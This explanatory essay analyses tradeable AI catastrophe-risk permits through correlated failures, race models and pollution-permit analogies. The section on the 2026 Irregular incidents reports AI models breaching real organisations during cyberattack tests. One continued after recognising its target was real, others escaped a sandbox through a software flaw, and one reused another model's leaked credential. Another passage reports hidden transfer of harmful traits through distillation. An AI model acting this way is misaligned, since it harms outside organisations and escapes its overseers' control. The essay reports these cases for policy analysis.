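*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how much AI models share forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors move exactly together. The average was 0.77, and it stayed about the same after Spiro dropped 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro describes the models as "a single oracle with noise" and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

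The 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters independently answer with random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the questions turn out to be yes. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75, because both forecasts are too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no.

This means the correlation alone is weak evidence of how much error the models share. It doesn't prove that their errors are unrelated, because all three were much more accurate than random numbers. Comparing the correlation with the human range is also inconclusive, because that range comes from earlier research on different questions. A simpler and more reliable result is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

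### The dispute over the baseline

To show that models fail together unusually often, an analyst needs a baseline for how often they would fail together if nothing connected them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the analyst has to choose this baseline and that the choice can determine the result. (Monoculture here means that different models behave too much alike.) Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues, so the criticism is partly directed at his own earlier work.

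Their main example is the difficulty of the questions. Suppose that two models take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model gets 90 percent of the easy ones right and 30 percent of the hard ones, and on any given question one model's result has no bearing on the other's. Both score 60 percent overall. An analyst who knows only these scores would expect both to fail on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of the questions. They actually both fail on 25 percent, because their failures cluster on the hard half. (The numbers are invented.)

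To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed a method that psychologists use to score exams. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

Φ(*a*θ + *d*),

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how much ability matters on that question. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated these quantities from all the models' answers, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, and checked whether the remainders still moved together.

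On Helm, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. One could conclude from this that the models fail together mostly because some questions are hard.

Jo and colleagues then showed that this conclusion depends on which other models are in the comparison. They first compared only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, and found almost no correlation beyond the baseline. As they added other developers' models, a correlation appeared among the OpenAI models, even though the OpenAI models' answers had not changed.

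This happened because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If the comparison includes only OpenAI models and they all miss a question, the question looks hard. Once other companies' models answer it correctly, it looks ordinary, and the OpenAI models' shared failure needs another explanation. The researchers got the same result with 40 similar programs trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, which looked unrelated until the researchers added other types of programs to the comparison.

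Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the baseline assigns a separate probability of success to each model on each question, which can reproduce the results. The statistics alone therefore can't determine how much agreement is excessive, so the analyst has to decide in advance what the baseline may explain.

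The researchers leave open whether the Helm models are truly independent or all so alike that the method cannot detect the similarity. They are more confident about the Hugging Face models, which formed two groups. These groups tended to match developer and model family, and did not correspond to strengths in different subjects. The researchers conclude that at least some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models is real.

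For a permit regulator, shared difficulty is itself a reason that failures overlap. A hard question can make two systems fail together, much as an earthquake can damage two reactors, but only if both systems face it. In the invented test above, the two models fail together 25 percent of the time if they get the same questions, but 16 percent of the time if each gets its own random selection.

Benchmarks give every model the same questions, but AI systems in use face different situations. The models' tendency to fail the same questions would therefore lead to joint catastrophes only where one trigger can affect several systems, such as a method of misuse that criminals try on every available model.

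### How training can spread a flaw

Spiro suggests three reasons why models from separate companies might share errors. The models learn from much of the same internet text, developers tune them in similar ways on human feedback, and nearly all use the same basic design, the transformer. Spiro didn't separate these causes, but found that even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, human forecasters' errors varied across subject areas in a similar way to the models' errors. This would fit the idea that models inherit biases from human writing, though the comparison covers only five subject areas.

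The effect of shared data is easier to see in theory. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when several simple programs that sort cases into two classes will all fail on the same case. Retraining on the same data can help if the failures come from random choices made during training, but it may not help at all if the data lack the relevant examples.

Suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can handle correctly only if it has seen a member of the group in training. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of containing none. If three developers train on that one dataset, there is a 37 percent chance that all three models have the same gap. If each collects its own 1,000 people, the chance that all three have it falls to 5 percent. But the chance that at least one has it rises to 75 percent, and this is the figure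 that corresponds to total risk. Separate data thus protect against all the systems failing at once, but they also give the group more chances to meet a system that fails. (The group and the sample sizes are invented.)

Flaws can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls, although nothing in the lists referred to them. A tendency to give harmful answers spread in the same way.

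This hidden transfer generally required both models to start from the same base model. It is therefore a reason to expect shared flaws in systems that different developers build on one base model, even if each developer inspects its training data. It is a much weaker reason to expect shared flaws in systems from companies that train their own base models from scratch.

### The Irregular incidents of 2026

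In 2026, a single mistake affected AI systems from several developers. Irregular, a contractor, tests how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Each model attacks a fictional target on a simulated network, usually with its normal safeguards off so that the developer can see its full abilities. The mistake was a configuration error that let some models reach the real internet, and a few broke into real organisations' computer systems.

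Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case from Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation. Google was the last of the four to disclose a case, in September. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' cases belonged to the same issue.

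Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told that they had no internet access. In one test, the name Irregular invented for the target company was also the domain name of a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the overlap to "human oversight" and reports that models attacked the real site in only a small fraction of runs.

The open connection was a common cause, but the models did not all respond to it the same way. The table is based on the developers' own accounts.

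| Model | Outside organisations breached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | One, in four separate runs | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | One security company, which it had not set out to attack | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea |
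| Internal research model (Anthropic) | One | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| OpenAI models | One website | Mistook the site for part of the simulation |
| Gemini (Google) | Three | Stopped in all three cases |

Google's entry comes from a statement by Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Anthropic notes that its own cases are not a controlled comparison. Its three models worked on different scenarios, so the differences may reflect the tests as well as the models.

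Breaches were rare even where the connection was open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had led to a breach, or one in 23,500. Irregular reports breaches in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If two developers had each made a single run, the shared error would almost certainly not have caused a breach at both, but over thousands of runs it caused at least one at each of four developers.

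Failures that are rare in single runs can still be strongly correlated across developers over a year. Suppose four developers each make 50,000 runs this year, and there is a 10 percent chance that the contractor leaves the connection open. Each run independently has a one-in-20,000 chance of ending in a breach if the connection is open, and no chance if it is closed. Each developer's chance of at least one breach is then 92 percent if the connection is open, and 9.2 percent overall.

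If the regulator treated such a breach as the catastrophe its permits cover, it would certify each developer at 9.2 percent. The summed risk would be 37 percent, but the total risk would be only 10 percent, because no breach can happen unless the connection is open. A guarantee that the connection is closed would therefore free 37 points' worth of permits but reduce total risk by only 10 points. The same kind of mismatch occurred in the earlier example, when A and B repaired their shared weakness.

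Irregular and its critics disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario and that the companies' disclosures do not describe "materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's account supports him because it describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. A permit regulator would count the whole group once under a cap on total risk, but would count every breach under a cap on the expected number.

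The disclosures also show how easily an outsider could misjudge the correlation. The four companies announced their cases separately over seven weeks, which Constantin notes made them look like a series of independent breakouts. A regulator that looked only at each developer's own safety record might have made the same mistake, because finding the common cause also required knowing which contractors the developers used.

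Two other incidents that summer had different causes. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas in Irregular's tests the connection was already open. OpenAI states that the Hugging Face breach is separate from the Irregular case, so it is not further evidence of the common cause at Irregular.

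The other incident occurred in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access but had not told the models clearly how they could use it. Models from two developers went beyond the limits of the test in 19 recorded events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not report how many runs each developer's models had made, so it is unclear from these counts which models were more likely to exceed the limits. In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that the other developer's model had left in public, so one system's failure made another's easier.

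### Why insurers worry about simultaneous losses

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether AI failures are correlated. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If they all come from one flaw in a model that every client uses, each year it has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. The average cost is the same in both cases, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

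The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. This is evidence that insurers take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that they have measured how likely it is.

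### From ordinary errors to catastrophes

Knowing exactly how often models make ordinary mistakes together would not be enough to work out the correlation between catastrophes. Suppose two systems each get a yearly score for how badly they behave, and the scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6. If any score in the worst tenth counts as a failure, then when one system fails, the other also fails about 39 percent of the time. If only the worst thousandth counts, the other also fails only about 9 percent of the time.

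The chance that one system causes a catastrophe when the other does could also be much higher than 9 percent. Suppose each system still has a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, but half of that chance comes from a single event that would make both fail catastrophically. The event would happen once in 2,000 years on average, so it would barely affect the correlation between everyday mistakes. But when one system caused a catastrophe, the other would too at least half the time. A regulator could not tell from tests on ordinary questions whether the true figure was closer to 9 percent or 50 percent.

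The incidents at Irregular don't supply the missing number either. They happened in tests with the usual safeguards off, and Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. They also became known because something went wrong at several companies, while shared faults that harm only one company, or none, are less likely to be discovered. All four developers had sent their models to the same contractor for the same kind of test, whereas a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon might try every company's model or only one. The overlap between the companies' risks would depend on how many models the terrorist tried.

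## Interaction: when one developer's risk depends on another's actions

The third premise is that a trade changes only the traders' own risks. Probability theory doesn't guarantee this. For example, after a sale from A to B, a third developer, C, might test its next system less thoroughly because B has pulled ahead.

This kind of effect is an interaction, which differs from correlation. Correlation describes how often systems fail together, given each one's probability of failing. If A and B share a flaw and A shuts down, B still has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With interaction, A's shutdown changes B's probability, perhaps to 0.8 or 1.3 percent. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a login credential that one developer's model left in public gave GPT-5.6 Sol a route it would not otherwise have had.

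Interaction is a more serious problem for a cap than correlation. If the certificates are accurate, capping the sum of the certified risks also caps total risk, however correlated the risks are. But when one developer's actions raise another's risk, a certificate that was accurate becomes too low, and total risk can exceed the cap.

### A trade that changes a third developer's risk

In a hypothetical market, developers A, B and C each run a system with an accurate certified catastrophe probability of 1 percent a year. A sells 0.5 percentage points to B, which uses them to release a stronger model early. Afraid of losing customers, C cuts its testing to catch up, which raises its probability to 1.3 percent.

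| | A | B | C | Permits | Sum of true probabilities | Total risk if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 points | 3.0% | 2.97% |
| After it, if C does nothing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 3.0 points | 3.0% | 2.97% |
| After C cuts its testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.0 points | 3.3% | 3.27% |

The regulator could recertify C at 1.3 percent. C would then have to restore its testing or buy another 0.3 points from A or B, and either would bring the sum back to 3.0 percent. But if recertification takes three months and risk builds up evenly over the year, the public bears about 0.075 points of extra risk in the meantime.

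B could also respond to C's purchase. If B raises its risk by 60 percent of what C buys, as C did in response to B, then C's 0.3 points lead B to add 0.18, which leads C to add 0.108, and so on. The two would need 0.75 points of permits in all, and A has only 0.5 left to sell. Some developer must then make a system safer, which is the purpose of the cap, but each round has exposed the public to extra risk until the certificates were updated.

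Recertification also burdens C with a problem that A and B's trade triggered. The trade itself would have left the sum unchanged only if A had given up 0.8 points for B's 0.5, an exchange rate of 1.6.

All of this assumes that the regulator notices what C has done, but a developer that tests less also produces less evidence to notice. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies overseen by private regulators, which a government licenses and pays. Companies in the model see how much a regulator has invested in detection before they decide how safe to be, and some behave safely only if the regulator is good. A competent recertifier could therefore deter C from cutting its testing.

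However, if the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator has little reason to stay good, because companies adapt to it and it then has few unsafe ones to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

### Why competition erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the classic account of why C might cut its testing. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

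A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event the cut adds ε to the probability of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

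*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level no team gains by changing its safety alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The same reasoning gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three with μ = 2, which means a capability gap between two teams can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

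| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. They show that a developer can take more risk even if its technology and values stay the same. This can happen because it has more rivals, dislikes them more or has learned how close they are, and a permit trade could change any of these factors.

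The race in this model has no element of luck, since the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. The more decisive the race, the more a small lead improves a state's odds. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping a precaution then increases the chance of winning by a larger amount.

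### When a longer lead lowers the risk

Suppose the leader buys permits from the team in second place and uses them to extend its lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead reduces the risk of disaster if the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team would not find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. That level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the capability gap between the two teams and *e* is their enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the trade widens the gap to 0.5, the risk falls to 50 percent. If the leader instead sells permits to the second team and the gap shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 90 percent.

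This depends on the second team not taking more risks to avoid losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so keeping it behind keeps the shared risk down. But a laggard that is highly hostile and not far behind will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A sale that puts such a rival further behind, but still within reach of winning, could therefore raise the shared risk even if the leader remains careful.

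The leader may also use its advantage to move faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research. Slowing the follower removes no danger while it is behind, but the leader adds danger if it uses the follower's permits to move further ahead. One-for-one trading would count these two changes as equal.

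Whether the leader presses on depends on the hazard and on what it expects the follower to do. If the hazard is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts level with the safety research and slightly ahead of its rival. If it expects the rival to slow down after drawing level, it waits. If it expects the rival to race whatever happens, it races, because waiting would earn it 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. A regulator that knew both firms' certified probabilities exactly would still not know which of these situations it was in.

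### Whether rivals speed up or slow down

The worked example assumed that C responds to the trade by taking more risk. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also gave a larger immediate reward, but it raised that player's chance of a setback after a win or tie.

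In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose it, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The researchers found both patterns in exploratory analysis, after their preregistered hypotheses failed. They had expected players to be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, but found no difference. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer that causes a catastrophe harms its rivals too.

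By contrast, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one laboratory's slowdown leads its competitors to slow down too. The paper models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. In the baseline, each spends half its computing power on research to make its AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe during an 18-month period of rapid progress is 75 percent. If one laboratory almost stops this research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A rule that made all three almost stop would reduce it to 6 percent.

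The rivals slow down because each is now more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But this response depends on how large the prize is relative to the value that every surviving laboratory in the model keeps whether or not it wins. With three laboratories at similar speeds, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down if the prize is more than three times that value, and to speed up if it is less. In Gan's baseline the prize is exactly three times that value, but the inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

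A permit trade would combine a slowdown by the seller with a speed-up by the buyer, so C could become either more or less cautious in response, and a regulator could not tell which from the permits. If C had become more cautious in the worked example and its probability had fallen to 0.8 percent, the true probabilities would have added up to 2.8 percent instead of 3.3.

### When a sale takes a competitor out of the race

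A developer might sell all its permits and leave the market. In Gan's model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe, which is 81 percent with four laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 53 percent with two. The chance falls because each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger, and that share is larger when there are fewer laboratories.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about recklessness. Each player in his model decides how far to restrain a technology that becomes catastrophic beyond some unknown point. Less restraint improves a player's odds of winning but makes catastrophe more likely. In one example, the player most eager to win values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Under his formula, the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7 percent with two players to 6.1 percent with three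 and 4.5 percent with five.

Adding a competitor affects incentives differently in Polborn's and Gan's models. In Polborn's, a catastrophe would kill all the players regardless of their number, and a small advantage is less likely to win when there are more players. In Gan's, each laboratory carries a smaller share of the industry's risk as the number of laboratories grows. When Gan instead fixes the risk per laboratory, adding laboratories can make each one more careful, but total risk still rises in the cases calculated because more laboratories could cause a catastrophe.

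In Polborn's model, a rival's higher certificate also need not mean higher total risk, because the danger depends only on the least restrained player. If A and B are both at 1 percent and A sells B half a point, total risk rises to 1.5 percent, since A's extra caution protects nobody from B. C could then loosen its restraint from 1 to 1.5 percent without adding to the total. A regulator that recertified C and made it buy half a point of permits would be charging it for a change that added no risk.

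### What a public register would reveal

A permit market would normally record who holds what, so rivals would learn from a large purchase that a developer is about to do something ambitious. Race models differ on whether rivals should have this information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut their precautions drastically if the gap is narrow.

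Fudenberg and Koh give a stronger argument for openness. Two firms can keep each other to a safe pace if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees cheating. If firms can hide new capabilities for some time before deploying them, a firm that cheats gains a larger lead before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can maintain the safe pace only if this delay is short enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other, so openness cannot help in this way. Developers that compete year after year are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so a prompt public register seems the better choice, although a large purchase could still alarm a rival.

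### Judging a system by what it adds

Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks under which each company's safeguards could depend on its competitors' safeguards. If B uses purchased permits to release a model with weaker safeguards, such a clause could let C weaken its safeguards too. The law would still require C to hold enough permits for the higher risk, unless the regulator accepted the clause's reasoning that C's system adds little to a danger that already exists.

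That reasoning relies on marginal risk, the difference one more system makes to risk given everything else already available. It is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already use one model to plan an attack, a second model with the same abilities gives them little new help. Blocking the second model would deprive its users of its benefits and hardly protect anyone.

The order of release then determines which developer appears dangerous. Suppose two equally capable models would each create a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe if released alone. With both available, the chance is 1.1 percent, and criminals are equally likely to use either. The regulator could certify the models in three ways. The last column shows what happens if the first developer withdraws its model and sells all its permits to a developer whose system poses an unrelated risk.

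| How the regulator judges each model | First model | Second model | Permits in use | True risk before the sale | True risk after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if it were the only one | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 points | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| With both available | 0.55% | 0.55% | 1.1 points | 1.1% | 1.55% |
| By what it added on release | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1 points | 1.1% | 2.0% |

(The numbers are invented, and the totals ignore the small chance of two catastrophes in one year.) The second and third methods describe the market accurately until the first model disappears. Criminals then turn to the second model, and its true probability of catastrophe rises to 1 percent while its certificate does not change. Only the first method keeps the true risk within the number of permits, but it overstates the risk by about 82 percent while both models are available.

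There are also objections to marginal risk as a standard for what a developer may do. A chemical plant with a 1 percent yearly chance of poisoning a town doesn't become acceptable because the plant next door is just as careless. The standard takes the neighbour's carelessness as given, when the obvious remedy is for both plants to improve. Developers can also get around it by adding risk in small steps. If three developers may each release anything that adds no more than 0.1 points to the existing risk, and each adds the full 0.1 every month, they can add 3.6 points in a year without breaking the rule.

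A cap would stop this last process if even the smallest additions needed permits. The moral objection is harder to answer when the marginal risk really is small. Two developers could each point to the other's model and claim to add only 0.1 points, although together they are responsible for 1.1. Marginal risk is the right measure of how much the risk would fall if one of them withdrew while the other stayed, but a regulator cannot use it to decide whether to let both continue.

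### Systems that make others safer or more dangerous

Some systems reduce the risk from others. Suppose that C's system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but also repairs software flaws that attackers could exploit with the help of A's and B's systems. A's and B's systems each carry a 1 percent risk with C's repairs and a 1.5 percent risk without them. If C closes and sells its permits to a newcomer whose system also carries a 1 percent risk but repairs nothing, the permits still total 3.0 points, but the true probabilities add up to 4.0 percent. Even if C closed and nobody replaced it, the sum would stay at 3.0 percent, because A's and B's risks would each rise by half a point.

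A's and B's certificates already reflect C's repairs, so if the regulator also rewarded C with extra permits, it would count the benefit twice. If C received another full point and sold it, the sum would rise to 4.0 percent. The extra permits would be justified only if A and B had to hold permits for the 1.5 percent risk they would pose without C.

Systems that are each safe on their own can also cause harm in combination.

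Developers can also help each other by sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. It would reduce risk, but a permit register would not record the exchange.

Shared safety research may reduce risk less than expected, because developers can respond to a safer technology by using it more aggressively. Stafford and colleagues find that this response can cancel or even reverse the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if laboratories kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. If a regulator lowered every certificate based on the research alone and let developers sell the freed permits, some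 of those permits would represent risk reductions that had not happened.

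## Pollutants that do not mix evenly, and hot spots

Pollution regulators have long dealt with permits whose harm depends on who holds them. Carbon dioxide doesn't pose this problem because it spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Soot mostly stays near its source. If a factory in open country sells a permit to emit a tonne of soot to a factory in a city, total emissions stay the same, but people in the city breathe dirtier air.

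Sulphur dioxide travels further and can fall as acid rain in another country, but where it falls still depends on where it started. Klaassen and Førsund (1994) explain in *Economic Instruments for Air Pollution Control* that this is why countries that wanted to share their cuts under a European sulphur treaty needed special rules. Even neighbouring plants can pollute very different places if one has a much taller chimney, as Tietenberg (1995) points out in *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters*.

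Soot and sulphur dioxide do not mix evenly in the air, so their harm depends on where a source emits them. Free trading of emission permits for these pollutants can create hot spots, places where pollution exceeds the safe level even though total emissions are within the cap.

### Sources, receptors and transfer coefficients

The standard model describes a region with sources, such as factories and power stations, and receptors, which are places where the regulator limits air pollution. A receptor doesn't need a monitor. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, suggest that the regulator choose places where a model of the region's air predicts high pollution. The limits can differ between receptors, for example to give densely populated areas more protection.

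A transfer coefficient links each source to each receptor. The coefficient *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the pollution that one unit emitted by source *i* adds at receptor *j*. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is what source *i* emits, *c*<sub>i</sub>(*e*<sub>i</sub>) is its cost of keeping emissions down to that level, and *L*<sub>j</sub> is the limit at receptor *j*, the regulator's problem is to

minimise *c*<sub>1</sub>(*e*<sub>1</sub>) + *c*<sub>2</sub>(*e*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *c*<sub>m</sub>(*e*<sub>m</sub>)

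while keeping

*d*<sub>1j</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2j</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>mj</sub>*e*<sub>m</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>j</sub> at every receptor *j*.

For an evenly mixed pollutant, all the coefficients are the same. The separate limits then reduce to a single cap on total emissions, and one-for-one trading is safe.

In an invented example where the coefficients differ, a northern and a southern plant each stand next to a town, and each would emit 30 tonnes of soot a day without controls. Each tonne adds 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre to the air in the nearer town and 0.1 in the other. The limit in both towns is 12 micrograms. If each plant emits 20 tonnes a day, both towns are exactly at the limit, with 10 micrograms from the nearer plant and 2 from the other.

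Removing a tonne costs the northern plant $100 and the southern plant $200. If permits trade one-for-one, the northern plant gains by selling the southern plant permits for 10 tonnes. The northern plant then emits 10 tonnes and the southern plant 30, so the total is still 40. Together they save $1,000 a day. Pollution in the northern town falls to 8 micrograms, but in the southern town it rises to 16, a third above the limit.

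Protecting the southern town would require a different exchange rate. An extra tonne from the southern plant adds 0.5 micrograms there, while a tonne less from the northern plant removes only 0.1, so the northern plant must give up five tonnes for each tonne the southern plant gains. At the costs above, the plants would not make this trade, because the northern plant would have to spend $500 to save the southern plant $200.

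### A separate permit for each receptor

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that markets could in principle deal with pollution if they treated each combination of polluter, victim and type of harm as a separate commodity. But Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, noted that each of these markets would have only one buyer and one seller, and so no competition. One of the two systems Montgomery analysed instead has one market for each receptor (a place that pollution reaches), and every source that pollutes that place must take part. A permit allows its holder to add a certain amount of pollution there.

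In the example, the regulator would issue 12 one-microgram permits for each town. Suppose a permit costs $125 a day for the northern town and $375 for the southern. To emit one more tonne, the northern plant needs half a permit for its own town and a tenth of one for the other, which together cost $100. By the same calculation, the southern plant pays $200. Each amount equals that plant's cost of removing a tonne, so neither plant gains by changing its emissions, and both towns stay at the limit.

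Montgomery proved that a competitive market of this kind meets every pollution limit at the lowest total cost, no matter how the regulator first distributes the permits. The regulator needs to know the transfer coefficients but not anyone's cost of cutting emissions.

The design is much harder for traders to use, because a plant that affects nine receptors must hold nine kinds of permit and may have to buy some while selling others. The guarantee covers only the receptors on the regulator's list, and Krupnick and colleagues warn that new hot spots can appear between them. The regulator could add or move receptors, but this would disrupt markets in which companies already hold permits.

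### A single pool of emission permits

The simplest design ignores location. The regulator caps total emissions, issues permits in tonnes and lets all sources trade them one-for-one. Traders follow just one market and one price, but the design limits only total emissions.

A regulator can protect every receptor by making the pool smaller, but this can be expensive. In the two-plant example, the pool would have to shrink from 40 tonnes to 24 to keep the southern town safe under any trade, because the southern plant might buy every permit. At the costs given, it would buy them all, and the northern plant would have to stop emitting.

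| Arrangement | Northern plant | Southern plant | Northern town | Southern town | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 18 µg | 18 µg | $0 |
| Permits for each receptor | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 12 µg | 12 µg | $3,000 |
| Single pool of 40 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 8 µg | 16 µg | $2,000 |
| Single pool of 24 tonnes | 0 tonnes | 24 tonnes | 2.4 µg | 12 µg | $4,200 |

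The safe pool costs 40 percent more than capping each plant at 20 tonnes. Atkinson (1983), in *Marketable Pollution Permits and Acid Rain Externalities*, found a similar result when he simulated the 25 largest sources of sulphur dioxide around Cleveland, Ohio. A rule without trading, which assigned cuts according to each source's contribution to local pollution, cost $123 million a year. A single pool small enough to meet the same local limits cost $158 million, and permits for each receptor cost $83 million.

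The pool was expensive because it made every source cut back until the worst receptor met its limit, even sources that hardly affected that receptor. Three power-station units had chimneys more than 160 metres high, which carried most of their pollution away from the city. These units had to remove 13 kilograms of sulphur dioxide a second under the single pool, compared with 2.5 under receptor permits.

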